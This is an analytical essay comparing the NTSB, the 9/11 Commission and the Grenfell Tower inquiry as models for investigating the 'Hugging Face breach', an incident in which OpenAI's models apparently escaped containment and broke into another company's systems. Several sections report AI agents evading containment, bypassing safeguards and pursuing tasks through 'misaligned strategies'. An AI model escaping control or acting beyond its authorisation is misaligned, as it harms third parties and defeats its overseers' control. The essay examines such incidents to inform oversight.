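On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to lead the investigation because the crash happened in international waters, but it delegated the work to the NTSB. Within weeks the Americans suspected that the relief first officer had put the aircraft into the dive on purpose. The NTSB considered handing the case to the FBI but kept it after Egyptian officials objected.

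In 2002 the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 to the relief first officer's flight control inputs, but said it had not determined why he made them. Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected this finding and argued that the controls on the aircraft's tail could have failed. Both governments had the same flight data and cockpit recording, in which the relief first officer repeats "I rely on God". Some Americans took this to mean he was preparing to die, while Egyptians pointed out that it is an everyday phrase.

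The NTSB had the better evidence. It tested the mechanical failures that Egypt proposed and found that none matched the aircraft's recorded movements. Its report also never called the crash a suicide, which would have been the most offensive conclusion. This did not persuade Egypt, whose national airline stood to be blamed if the aircraft was sound, with or without a finding of suicide.

The positions were reversed after March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. Ethiopia investigated, and the American manufacturer and regulator had the most to lose. In their December 2022 report, Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS, flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor had given it the wrong angle of the aircraft. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but complained that the Ethiopians had neglected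 the crew's handling of speed and trim. It also thought a bird had probably broken the sensor, while the Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault. French investigators, who had also taken part, similarly criticized the report's treatment of the crew's actions. When Ethiopia published the report without the NTSB's latest comments, the NTSB published them separately.

Ethiopia owns Ethiopian Airlines, so each government preferred the explanation that was kinder to its own side. That doesn't make either of them wrong. Both investigations had plenty of technical skill and good recorder data, and in both, the two sides largely agreed on what the recorders had captured but disputed the causes. The Ethiopian dispute was milder because both governments accepted a cause that hurt Boeing.

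A defender of the NTSB can answer that these were foreign governments, which seldom deal with the board. American manufacturers, airlines and unions deal with it repeatedly, so they have more reason to stay on good terms with it. Large AI developers would probably behave like the manufacturers, because they would expect to face an AI board many times. Campaign groups and legislators might behave more like Egypt, because they could reject an important report with few consequences for themselves.

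### An NTSB for AI

In *The Guardian* on 8 September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, proposed a federal body for AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that when planes crash or chemical plants explode, government experts arrive with the power to compel evidence, preserve records and tell the public what happened. They wrote that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do this for the Hugging Face breach. As far as they knew, the only people who had examined it "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

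They took the NTSB as their model but added limits to protect developers.

| | NTSB | Arnold and Llerena's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **What starts a case** | Any civil aviation accident, and selected accidents elsewhere | Clear triggers |
| **Evidence** | Subpoenas, sworn testimony, a duty on operators to preserve wreckage and records | Power to compel documents and testimony, and staff to examine the AI systems involved |
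| **Outside help** | Parties, consultants and other agencies | Partnership with experts such as METR |
| **Scope** | The accident, plus wider studies of safety problems and of government agencies | The incident only |
| **Trade secrets** | The board may share them among parties but tries to keep them confidential | Legal protection for certain confidential information |
| **Other investigators** | Police or the FBI take the lead if the event was a crime | One agency, with priority over others |

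The power to compel evidence would be the largest improvement over current arrangements. The Cyber Safety Review Board, the nearest American precedent in computing, had no subpoena power.

Giving one agency priority would be harder to arrange. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were all making inquiries. Several of them can punish OpenAI and would be reluctant to stand aside. Breaking into another company's computers also looks a lot like a crime, and the NTSB gives up the lead once the authorities decide that an event was criminal. An AI board that copied that rule could lose the cases that people most want explained.

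Limiting an investigation to one incident might reassure developers but make some findings impossible. The NTSB can study problems that recur across accidents and judge whether the regulator did its job. An AI board that looked only at the breach might establish how the agents got out but have no authority to ask whether other companies run their tests the same way.

### Where the comparison with aviation weakens

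Aviation investigators have decades of cases to draw on, but *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts just three major incidents of AI agents evading containment and taking unauthorised actions as of September 2026. If an AI board's first report were about the most disputed event of the year, readers would have no earlier work to judge the board by, and each faction would decide whether to trust it based on whether they liked the findings.

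An AI board could get people used to its methods by investigating a sample of minor incidents every year and publishing the facts. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) reported that the two companies were reviewing cases in which models had bypassed safeguards or acted without authorisation. The NTSB also works mostly on little-noticed cases. It adopted 1,436 reports in 2025, few of which made the news. Developers would prefer narrower triggers for investigation than this approach would require.

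Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. The airlines that fly an airliner, the mechanics who repair it and the FAA inspectors who certified it all understand it well enough to challenge the manufacturer. The Hugging Face breach, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, was driven mainly by a model that existed only inside the company, so no customer had used it. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) calls the new details of the breach "scary" but the limits of the outside investigation "terrifying".

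This would also make it hard to find parties to the investigation. Hugging Face could speak for the victims, but its engineers knew nothing about how OpenAI had trained the model. Anthropic or Google could have understood the training, but OpenAI would have objected to letting competitors see it. An AI board would probably need more in-house experts than the NTSB does, and would have to compete with the developers' salaries to hire them. Universities and nonprofits could supply some, as long as they did not depend on the developers for money or access.

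Even with full access, investigators need a standard to measure the evidence against. Boeing's design called for four bolts, so nobody had to debate whether an aircraft without them was defective. AI has no comparable specification, and engineers disagree about how strong a sandbox should be, how much a developer should watch a test, and how heavily training should penalise an agent for getting round an obstacle. OpenAI even changed its mind about what kind of event this was. It first treated the breach as a security problem, then concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", meaning roughly that they pursued their tasks in ways the company did not intend. An investigator hired in July to study security might have asked the wrong questions.

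Finally, the factions in AI disagree about whether the hazard is real, whereas everyone in aviation agrees that crashes are dangerous. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers saw the breach as the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) concludes that self-serving hype about rogue AI pushes regulators towards the wrong remedies. Nguyen et al., who want to hold management responsible, argue that an investigation focused on how the models behaved could give the company a defence.

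A vote on a single probable cause would draw the board into that argument. If it named the model's behaviour, Klonick's camp would think it had fallen for the hype, and if it named the sandbox, researchers who fear loss of control would think it had missed the point. An AI board could reduce the damage by publishing its factual reports, with each party's corrections attached, months before it voted on causes. It could also list several contributing causes and state what evidence would show that the breach would have happened without each one. The factions would still fight over which cause to fix first, but they would have to argue from the same chronology.

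## The case for a commission balanced between the parties: the 9/11 Commission

Few legislators can check a technical board's reading of AI logs, so they have to trust its expertise. A commission with equal numbers from each party can give them another reason to accept the findings, because they can see who signed the report. A Republican who distrusts investigators in general may still believe a finding that hurts Republicans if five well-known Republicans have studied the evidence and signed it.

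The signatures matter only if the signers could have refused to sign and had some motive to do so. A partisan learns very little from agreement among ten mild independents, but when ten people whom the party leaders picked to protect their own side agree, either they found the evidence too strong to dispute or they left out whatever they could not agree on.

The best-known example is the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, or 9/11 Commission. In July 2004, during a presidential election campaign, its five Republicans and five Democrats signed a 567-page report without dissent.

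### A commission its leaders expected to fail

The historian Ernest May, the commission's senior adviser, writes in History News Network's *When Government Writes History* that President George W. Bush and Republican leaders in Congress agreed to the commission only under heavy pressure from the victims' families. Congress gave it a small budget and 18 months. Bush's first choice as chair, Henry Kissinger, withdrew after 16 days because the families wanted him to name his consulting firm's clients. George Mitchell, the Democrats' first choice as vice chair, withdrew too.

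Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor of New Jersey, and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic former congressman from Indiana, replaced the commission's original chair and vice chair. In their memoir, *Without Precedent* (2006), they wrote that Washington had set them up to fail. Kean explained that anyone who wanted a commission to fail would give it a controversial subject, let the leaders of each party choose five members, and ask for the report in election season. Agreement would also impress people most under those conditions.

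A survey of congressional commissions for the law and policy site Just Security, introduced by Wright, sets out the 9/11 Commission's rules. The president appointed the chair, the Democratic leader in the Senate appointed the vice chair, and the four party leaders in Congress appointed two members each. No more than five members could belong to one party, and none could hold government office. A subpoena needed either the agreement of the chair and vice chair or six votes out of ten. Neither party could therefore subpoena embarrassing documents on its own, or block a subpoena to protect its officials if one of its members voted with the other party.

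Kean and Hamilton ran the commission together, although Hamilton was formally Kean's deputy. They issued only three subpoenas, to the FAA, the Defense Department and New York City, and got most of their other evidence by negotiation. Their staff examined about 2.5 million documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people.

The hardest negotiation was over the President's Daily Brief, the secret intelligence summary that the CIA sends to the White House each morning. The White House at first refused all access, then let two people read the full set: Philip Zelikow, the commission's executive director and a Republican, and Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic commissioner who had served in Bill Clinton's Justice Department. A review team wrote the other commissioners a 7,000-word report on the important items. An AI investigation could handle trade secrets similarly, by letting one reader from each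 side of the dispute see everything and agree on a summary.

The commissioners also gave way when the CIA refused to let them question captured members of al-Qaeda or the interrogators. They had to rely on the agency's own interrogation reports, which May says the staff never fully trusted. May thinks the commission could have gotten access if it had tried.

### What the families added

The victims' families gave the commission power that no statute could, because politicians can dismiss a committee chair far more easily than a bereaved relative. *Parrhesiastic Accountability* (Simon 2005) compares the families to the chorus in a Greek play, since they sat through the main public hearings and criticised anyone who obstructed the search for answers, including the president and the commission itself.

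The Hugging Face breach left no bereaved families. Its direct victims were companies, which have lawyers to advise them and commercial relationships to protect, so they are unlikely to spend a year at hearings embarrassing the White House. Parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death might do that, but that is a different kind of incident. A commission on escaped agents would have to get its leverage from its statute, so the wording of its subpoena power would matter more than it did in 2002.

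### The dispute over Philip Zelikow

The rules required party balance among the commissioners but not the staff. Zelikow had written a book with Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser. Holland's *An Old Schism Haunts the 9/11 Commission* reports that he had also worked on her transition team in 2000 and 2001, played a key part in demoting the counterterrorism chief Richard Clarke, and later helped draft the administration's national security strategy. He was thus directing an inquiry into decisions he had helped make. In March 2004 a committee of the victims' families called for his resignation.

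Philip Shenon, who covered the commission for *The New York Times*, wrote that investigators on the staff believed Zelikow had repeatedly tried to minimise the administration's failures. Former commissioners and staff immediately disputed this, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inside the 9/11 Commission*. Shenon also told History News Network that Zelikow had more influence over the final text than several commissioners did.

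Zelikow's defenders make two good points. Hamilton, a Democrat, was the first to approach him about the job, and all ten commissioners had to accept every line of the report. But May, who makes both points, was an old friend of Zelikow's and had written a book with him. Review by ten people also protects better against slanted claims than against omissions, since a commissioner can strike out a claim but may never learn about a document that the staff did not pass on. An AI commission would need both sides to approve its director, and the director would have to stay out of any part of the inquiry that involved a former employer.

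### How ten partisans came to sign one text

Zelikow and May wanted to write a history that people would still read in fifty years. By March 2003 they had a detailed outline, which they hid from most of the commissioners for weeks because they feared an early argument about the report's structure would split the commissioners along party lines. Hamilton cared more about the recommendations, but he saw that a history would let the commissioners debate what happened before they argued about what it meant.

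The commission agreed on its wording in stages. Its staff published 17 interim reports, according to The New York Review of Books, and read them out at public hearings. Each report gave the drafters sentences that both parties had already accepted, and they reused some of these in the final report. They cut interpretive language, even adjectives and adverbs. They put the recommendations in two chapters at the end, so a reader could accept the history and reject the proposals.

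The subject also helped, because the plot developed mostly under Clinton, a Democrat, and succeeded under Bush, a Republican. The drafters could therefore balance any point that embarrassed one administration with one that embarrassed the other.

The commissioners also grew loyal to each other. When Bush's attorney general, John Ashcroft, publicly blamed Gorelick for failed counterterrorism policies, the Republican commissioners were among her strongest defenders. One of them, Slade Gorton, recalled in an interview that "the associations inside the group became more important than those outside" (quoted in Tama 2011, *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*). He and others decided not to write minority opinions because dissents would have weakened the report. Loyalty and the wish to protect the report are less flattering explanations of the commission's unanimity than the force of the evidence,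 but all three probably contributed.

### Who accepted the report

The publisher printed 600,000 copies of the commission's report for the day of release and another half-million within a week. Over the next eight months, people bought about two million copies and downloaded it 6.9 million times. Sales are better evidence of interest than of belief, but a Pew Research Center poll in July 2004 found that about six in ten Americans approved of the commission's work, with similar support in both parties.

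The best evidence of acceptance is that Congress adopted two of the commission's proposed remedies, creating a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre in December 2004. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees had opposed the changes at first but gave way under public pressure.

Part of the public never believed the official account. In a 2006 poll by Scripps Howard and Ohio University, 36% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that federal officials had taken part in the attacks, or had let them happen so the country could go to war in the Middle East. The poll cannot show whether the report reduced this suspicion, but a bipartisan endorsement gives no reassurance to people who think both parties are involved in a plot.

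Richard Posner, a federal judge, attacked the report for a different reason, the commission's "misguided quest for unanimity" (quoted in Anderson, 2005, *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*). The Hoover Institution, which co-published Posner's book, summarises his view that the commission's analysis was superficial and exaggerated the benefits of centralising intelligence. According to Hoagland, in *Intelligence reform is falling short*, Posner also objected to what he called a "massive public relations effort", in which the families took part, to win support before anyone could read the report. If Posner was right about centralisation, the commission won agreement on a mistaken recommendation.

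### Did the commissioners buy agreement by leaving out responsibility?

They largely did. They wrote in the preface that "our aim has not been to assign individual blame". In his review, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004) praises the history but complains that the commissioners neither identified the responsible officials nor based their recommendations on the events they had described. Falkenrath had worked in Bush's White House, so his criticism did not come from an opponent of the administration.

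May is the most useful critic because he helped write the report and admired it. He calls it "probably too balanced". At least half of the fifty or so professional staff came from national security agencies or the committees that oversaw them, and some expected to go back, so they offset criticism with praise, some of it undeserved. The report treated the two presidents even more gently. Clarke had charged that Bush's advisers considered terrorism important but not urgent. May thinks this was plainly true of both administrations, but the commissioners avoided endorsing it.

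The commissioners also left out part of the question of why al-Qaeda attacked. Some people believe the reason was American support for Israel and for governments such as Saudi Arabia's. May disagrees, but he says the report gives little of the evidence for that view because the commissioners thought foreign policy too controversial to discuss except in recommendations about the future. Elsewhere they printed contradictory statements side by side and left the reader to guess which was right. For example, they wrote that scepticism about Clinton's 1998 missile strikes probably made later strikes harder to order, then quoted his national security adviser saying he had felt no constraint.

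A defender of the commission can reply that a report naming guilty officials would probably have split the commissioners five to five, and that even the agreed facts would then have been seen as one party's version. This is plausible, and the facts were valuable. The staff insisted on a separate chapter on the warnings of summer 2001 so that readers could judge what officials should have noticed. But if the defender is right, the commission's success shows only that opposed parties can agree on facts and remedies, which is less than many of the families wanted.

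An AI commission would face similar pressure from its staff. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or may want to, so they could soften a report for the same reasons the former CIA officers did, without anyone telling them to.

### January 6: the same design without the balance of blame

In May 2021 the House passed a bill to create a commission on the 6 January attack on the Capitol, when supporters of Donald Trump tried to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. The bill closely copied the 9/11 design, with five members from each party, none of them in office, and shared control of subpoenas. Thirty-five House Republicans voted for it. The Senate vote was 54 to 35 in favor, six short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster.

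The House then created a select committee of its own members. Speaker Nancy Pelosi rejected two of Republican minority leader Kevin McCarthy's nominees, and he withdrew the others. The committee had seven Democrats and two Republicans, Liz Cheney and Adam Kinzinger, who had both voted to impeach Trump. All nine endorsed the final report in December 2022, but this did little to persuade Republicans, whose leaders had chosen neither Cheney nor Kinzinger. The Republican National Committee had already censured both. A Monmouth University poll in August 2022 found that the televised hearings had hardly changed opinions of Trump's responsibility.

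None of this makes the January 6 committee's findings wrong. Without hostile members, the committee could move quickly, and it named the person it held responsible and recommended criminal charges, which the 9/11 Commission would not do. But membership was not the only difference between the two cases. The 9/11 commissioners were investigating a foreign enemy's attack and could divide the embarrassment between two administrations. A January 6 commission would have had nothing comparable to blame on Democrats, so Republican leaders had much more to lose from any honest report, whoever wrote it.

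### Which commissions change policy

In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, the political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 American national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He defines a commission as a temporary advisory panel with at least one private citizen among its members. Tama checked whether the government adopted each commission's main proposals within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, mostly commissioners, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from one to five. The 9/11 Commission scored 4.61, against a median of 2.95 and a low of 1.33 for a panel on women in the armed forces (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues 2012, *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*).

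Commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch created them, and if their mandate was narrow. Presidents appoint panels faster than Congress does, and a narrow subject makes unanimity easier. Tama also tested whether expertise explained influence and concluded that political credibility usually mattered more. This weakens the case for a purely technical AI board, at least if its findings are meant to lead to new laws.

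The 9/11 Commission met only one of the three conditions, because Congress created it and gave it a very broad mandate. It made up for this with unanimity and a long campaign for its proposals. The members continued that campaign with private money after the commission closed.

The commission that Bush appointed in 2004 to investigate the faulty intelligence about Iraqi weapons fits the pattern better. Bush wanted to defuse a scandal before an election, and Democrats complained that the mandate left out how the White House had used the intelligence. Yet the commission's unanimous report led him to reorganise parts of the FBI over its director's objections. The narrow mandate made reform easier and kept the most disputed question out of the report.

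Tama's results warrant some caution. People who served on a commission may overrate its influence. Congress may also act more easily on subjects where commission members easily agree, in which case unanimity explains less of a commission's success. Tama also counts a reform as a success whether or not it did any good.

| Body | Seats | Serving members of Congress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 Commission (2002–04) | 5 Republicans, 5 Democrats | None | Unanimous; Congress enacted many proposals |
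| Iraq Study Group (2006) | 5 Republicans, 5 Democrats | None | Unanimous; Bush rejected the main proposals |
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2009–11) | 6 chosen by Democrats, 4 by Republicans | None | All four Republican choices dissented |
| Fiscal commission (2010) | 18 from both parties | 12 | Only 11 approved the proposals |
| January 6 committee (2021–22) | 7 Democrats, 2 Republicans | All | Unanimous; Republican leaders rejected it |

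Serving politicians seem to make agreement harder, though five cases are too few to prove it. A member of Congress can win publicity by dissenting, while former officials have little to gain from it. Good Authority's *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, also by Tama, notes that the intelligence committees of both houses investigated 9/11 before the commission did, and split along party lines over blame. The House's inquiry into COVID-19 ended with the two parties publishing separate reports.

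### Proposals for Congress to investigate AI agents

Most current proposals would nonetheless give the job to serving legislators. Lieu (2025), a Democratic congressman from California, wanted to turn the House's AI task force into a select committee that could hear sworn testimony and hire its own staff. After the Hugging Face breach, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, made a similar proposal for the Senate (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants a joint select committee of both houses.

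Some advocates have also settled on the lesson before the inquiry starts. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) wants the government to evaluate systemic failures "with an eye toward establishing meaningful regulation". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, written for Public Citizen, Branch (2026) calls the breach a foreseeable failure of governance. Both may be right, but an opponent of regulation would say that a committee given Toh's mandate had decided the answer in advance, and would discount its report.

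Branch also asks what happened between the time Hugging Face repelled the intruders and the time OpenAI discovered the activity in its own systems. Any faction could accept that question. The answer depends on records, and it could embarrass OpenAI without settling whether the country needs a new law. A commission might do well to begin with such questions, as the 9/11 commissioners began with the chronology.

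Congress's first efforts have leaned towards one party or struggled to get witnesses. In August, 29 House members signed a letter demanding an explanation from OpenAI, and 22 signed one to Anthropic. *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (Rozen, 2026) describes the signers as a coalition of Democrats. The Republican senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on 30 September, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The senators who attended disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

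The Democrats' victory in the November midterms gives them control of both houses from January 2027 and makes a committee more likely. Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, asked the candidates for Senate majority leader to consider a select committee, partly as a way of "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Such language is ordinary in a leadership race, but Republicans could quote it against every finding the committee made. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, responded with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

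Van Hollen's plan also calls for moving AI bills through the Senate, and Hickenlooper wants a plan for regulation on the first day. If Congress legislates first, the investigators will report too late to influence the law. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011, after Congress had passed its main financial reform in 2010. But waiting for the findings is also a problem. The 9/11 Commission reported almost three years after the attacks, and an AI commission that took as long would be reporting on obsolete models.

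### The factions that neither party represents

The AI factions cut across the parties, so a commission with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats might not contain any disagreement about AI. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal are pressing for a vote on their joint AI bill. In July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to let the government shut down rogue models. Party leaders could fill all ten seats with people who think like these four, or with people who want no new rules at all. Either commission might well produce a unanimous report, but the signatures would mean little because no member had a motive to refuse to sign.

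Neither the researchers who fear loss of control nor the people who regard that fear as hype have a party of their own to appoint commissioners. Civil rights groups have allies among Democrats, but Democratic leaders might prefer a former senator to a specialist in automated discrimination. Developers can lobby both parties, but neither party exists to represent them.

Congress could instead choose commissioners for their views on the disputed questions. Before taking a seat, each candidate would publish what they think caused the incident and what evidence would change their mind. If a commissioner who had blamed the sandbox later signed a finding that blamed the model's training, readers could see that the evidence had changed that commissioner's mind. Developers could check the facts, as the parties to an NTSB investigation do, but they should not vote, because a commission that aims at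 unanimity gives every voting member a veto.

Somebody would still have to decide which views deserve a seat, and that choice would be contested. The experience of the January 6 committee suggests that the factions should pick their own representatives. Cheney had been the third-ranking Republican in the House, but her party still disowned her findings, partly because a Democrat had appointed her. Researchers who fear loss of control could just as easily disown a colleague picked by a senator. They would find it harder to disown someone they had nominated themselves, although a faction free to choose may send the person least likely to sign any report.

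## The case for a public inquiry led by a judge: Grenfell Tower

A British public inquiry gives no faction a seat, which avoids arguments over who should get one. A chair, usually a serving or retired judge, decides what happened, either alone or with one or two colleagues. Everyone with a stake takes part through lawyers, who see the evidence in advance and suggest questions for the witnesses. Supporters think people will accept an unwelcome finding if they have watched lawyers test the evidence in public and the victims have helped to test it.

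The Grenfell Tower inquiry is a hard test of that belief. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire in a 24-storey block of council flats in west London spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people. The prime minister, Theresa May, announced an inquiry the next day. The inquiry published its final report in September 2024.

### What the minister controls and what the chair controls

The *Inquiries Act 2005* lets a minister set up an inquiry into events that have caused public concern. The minister chooses the panel, writes the terms of reference, and can later amend them, suspend the inquiry while a criminal case runs, or end it early. A panel member may not have a direct interest in the matter or a close association with an interested party, unless nobody could reasonably think the connection affected the panel's impartiality.

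Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the inquiry into infected blood, complained that the minister who decides whether to hold an inquiry may want to defend their own department. Williams (2026) cites his complaint in *Public inquiries*, a paper for the Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research.

Once the inquiry begins, the chair has more power than most American investigators. The chair can order anyone in the country to testify, hand over documents or produce an object for testing, and refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime. The public can attend or watch hearings unless the chair or the minister restricts access, for example to protect national security or commercially sensitive information. An AI developer would probably ask for such restrictions often. Witnesses can withhold whatever a civil court would let them withhold, including answers that might incriminate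 them.

*The Inquiry Rules 2006* let the chair name "core participants" after considering whether a person played a direct and significant role in the events, has a significant interest in an important part of them, or may face serious criticism. Victims and suspects therefore have the same status. *Issues relating to Core Participants* (Jacobs, 2022) says they can make opening and closing statements, see the evidence that concerns them, and question witnesses if the chair agrees. Normally, only the panel and the inquiry's own lawyers ask questions. This protects survivors from cross-examination by a manufacturer's lawyer, but the inquiry's lawyers may leave out the question a survivor most wanted to ask.

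The panel cannot seriously criticise anyone in its report without first sending them a warning letter and giving them a reasonable chance to reply, according to the rule quoted in Birketts' *What is a core participant?* The letters make it harder for people to complain afterwards that nobody heard their side. They also take time, which is partly why the Grenfell panel published its report 22 months after hearing closing statements in November 2022.

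Finally, an inquiry cannot rule on civil or criminal liability. The official notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005* acknowledge that people often feel strongly that an inquiry should decide who is to blame, but explain that inquiries are not courts. Under the Act, the panel must also not withhold facts just because readers might infer liability from them. A judge can therefore write that a company deceived its customers and leave a court to decide whether the deception was fraud.

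### A judge whom the survivors did not choose

May appointed Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired appeal court judge who had specialised in commercial law. Many survivors distrusted him from the start. In 2014 he had ruled that a London council could offer a homeless mother of five a house near Milton Keynes, about 50 miles away, and the Supreme Court had overturned the decision. He also said early on that he doubted his inquiry could be as broad as residents wanted. The terms of reference left out general questions of social housing policy and did not mention race, although most of the dead came from ethnic minorities.

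At a hearing in December 2017, Leslie Thomas, a barrister for bereaved families, told Moore-Bick to look at the panel and the lawyers and ask, "does it pass the smell test?" (quoted by Williams). According to Flinders, Moore-Bick had already refused to appoint a survivor or resident, because others who were deeply involved might then see him as partial. This was reasonable, since the cladding manufacturer could have asked for a seat on the same grounds. But he was asking the families to accept a panel of one, chosen by the prime minister, whose government was itself under suspicion.

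The families wanted May to appoint a more diverse panel, and she refused. Some of them took her to court and lost. The judges held that the Act required her to appoint people with the necessary expertise, but did not require her to appoint a panel. But more than 150,000 people signed the families' petition, and in May 2018, just before Parliament debated it, she agreed to add two members for the inquiry's second phase.

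The people the government then chose included Benita Mehra, an engineer. She had been president of the Women's Engineering Society, which had received a grant from a charitable foundation linked to Arconic, the company that made Grenfell's cladding panels. Survivors objected when they found out, and she resigned in January 2020, two days before the second phase of hearings opened.

Nobody showed that the grant had affected Mehra's judgement, and a minister could have argued that the link was too remote to matter under the Act. The families applied a stricter test, and they prevailed because the inquiry needed them to keep taking part. An AI panel would be more vulnerable to such objections, because developers employ many of the specialists and fund research by many of the others. Publishing every candidate's ties and letting the likely core participants object before the appointment would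 be safer than having a member resign just before the hearings.

### The promise to witnesses

The second phase covered how the tower came to have combustible cladding. Within days of the phase opening, witnesses from the firms involved in the refurbishment warned that they might refuse to answer questions, because the police were investigating the same events. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2011) had already pointed out that witnesses who feared prosecution might rely on their right not to incriminate themselves.

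Moore-Bick asked the attorney general for help, and in February 2020 she promised that prosecutors would not use a witness's own spoken evidence against that witness. Prosecutors could still use documents and other people's testimony, and witnesses who lied to the inquiry could still face charges. Some of the bereaved were furious because they thought the promise protected the people they most wanted prosecuted.

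The inquiry did get insiders to testify. Jonathan Roper, a former junior manager at Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, said the company had added fire-resistant boards to a safety test without disclosing them, so that its product would pass. He said he had felt he was being asked to lie for commercial gain. The families heard this directly from someone involved, and a judge's summary would not have had the same effect.

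The inquiry could not compel witnesses outside the UK to testify. Several people from Arconic's French subsidiary refused, citing a French law that restricts giving evidence to foreign proceedings. Grenfell's panel could manage without their testimony because it had their emails. A British inquiry into a Californian developer would face the same difficulty with nearly every important witness.

### What the two reports found

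Moore-Bick's first report, in October 2019, covered the night of the fire. He found that an electrical fault in a fridge-freezer had started it and that the tenant was not to blame. The fire spread mainly because of the cladding, which was made of thin aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The outer walls did not comply with building regulations.

Moore-Bick also criticised the London Fire Brigade. Its officers had kept telling residents to stay in their flats, which is sound advice in a block that can contain a fire. They also had no plan for evacuating a block if a fire spread. He concluded that an order to evacuate between 1.30 and 1.50 a.m. would probably have saved lives.

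The second report ran to about 1,700 pages and concluded that all the deaths had been avoidable. The panel described decades of failure by central government, which had known that such cladding was dangerous and had not acted. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation. It also carefully graded the responsibility of the architects, the contractors, the council and the organisation that managed the building. Although the panel was barred from deciding liability, it went much further than the 9/11 commissioners had in assigning responsibility.

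The inquiry made 104 recommendations, 46 in its first report and 58 in its second, and cost more than £170 million. According to Institute for Government figures that Williams cites, the average British inquiry cost £69.4 million in the decade after 2014 and took about two and a half years.

### Who accepted the findings

**The bereaved and survivors** mostly accepted the final report's account of what happened and who was responsible. This is weak evidence for the model, because the report confirmed what many of them had been saying since 2017. Some still rejected the inquiry, including Hisam Choucair, who lost six relatives. He said he had never asked for it and that it had only delayed justice. Grenfell United, which represents many of the families, treated the report as a step towards prosecutions. The families cared at least as much about punishment as about an agreed account of events,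 and the Act prevented the panel from punishing anyone.

The manufacturers conceded very little. During the hearings the inquiry's lead lawyer, Richard Millett, called the companies' statements a "merry-go-round of buck-passing". After the final report, Arconic's subsidiary denied that it had sold an unsafe product or misled anyone. Kingspan, which had made a small part of the insulation, admitted past failings in its British business but stressed that the panel had not found that they caused the fire. The companies contested what the emails and tests proved, as one would expect from firms that still faced a criminal investigation, but they didn't claim that either had been fabricated.

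The fire service is the best example of a group accepting findings that hurt it, though this took some time. The brigade's commissioner, Dany Cotton, had told the inquiry that she would not have changed anything about the response. Moore-Bick specifically criticized that remark, and Cotton left her post early under pressure from the families. The firefighters' union complained that the inquiry had judged the people who ran into the building years before it judged those who had covered it in combustible material. But by the time of the second report, the brigade said it had carried out every recommendation the first had made to it.

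The government accepted most of both reports. In September 2024 Sir Keir Starmer, who had been prime minister for two months, apologised on behalf of the British state, and his ministers later accepted 49 of the 58 new recommendations in full and nine in principle. The apology was politically easy for Starmer because the most recent failures had happened under his opponents. Michael Gove, the Conservative housing secretary, had made a more significant concession in 2023 when he acknowledged that the government's own guidance had been faulty and ambiguous. Remedies were harder to agree on, and in 2022 the Conservative government declined to adopt the first report's recommendation to require evacuation plans for individual disabled residents.

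### The criminal case nine years later

By late 2026 nobody had been charged over the deaths. On 30 September the police gave prosecutors their full files and asked them to consider offences including corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Prosecutors have promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027. The files cover 54 people and 20 organisations. The organisations include Kensington and Chelsea council and the housing ministry, according to Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026). The ministry is therefore a suspect as well as one of the departments that must act on the inquiry's recommendations.

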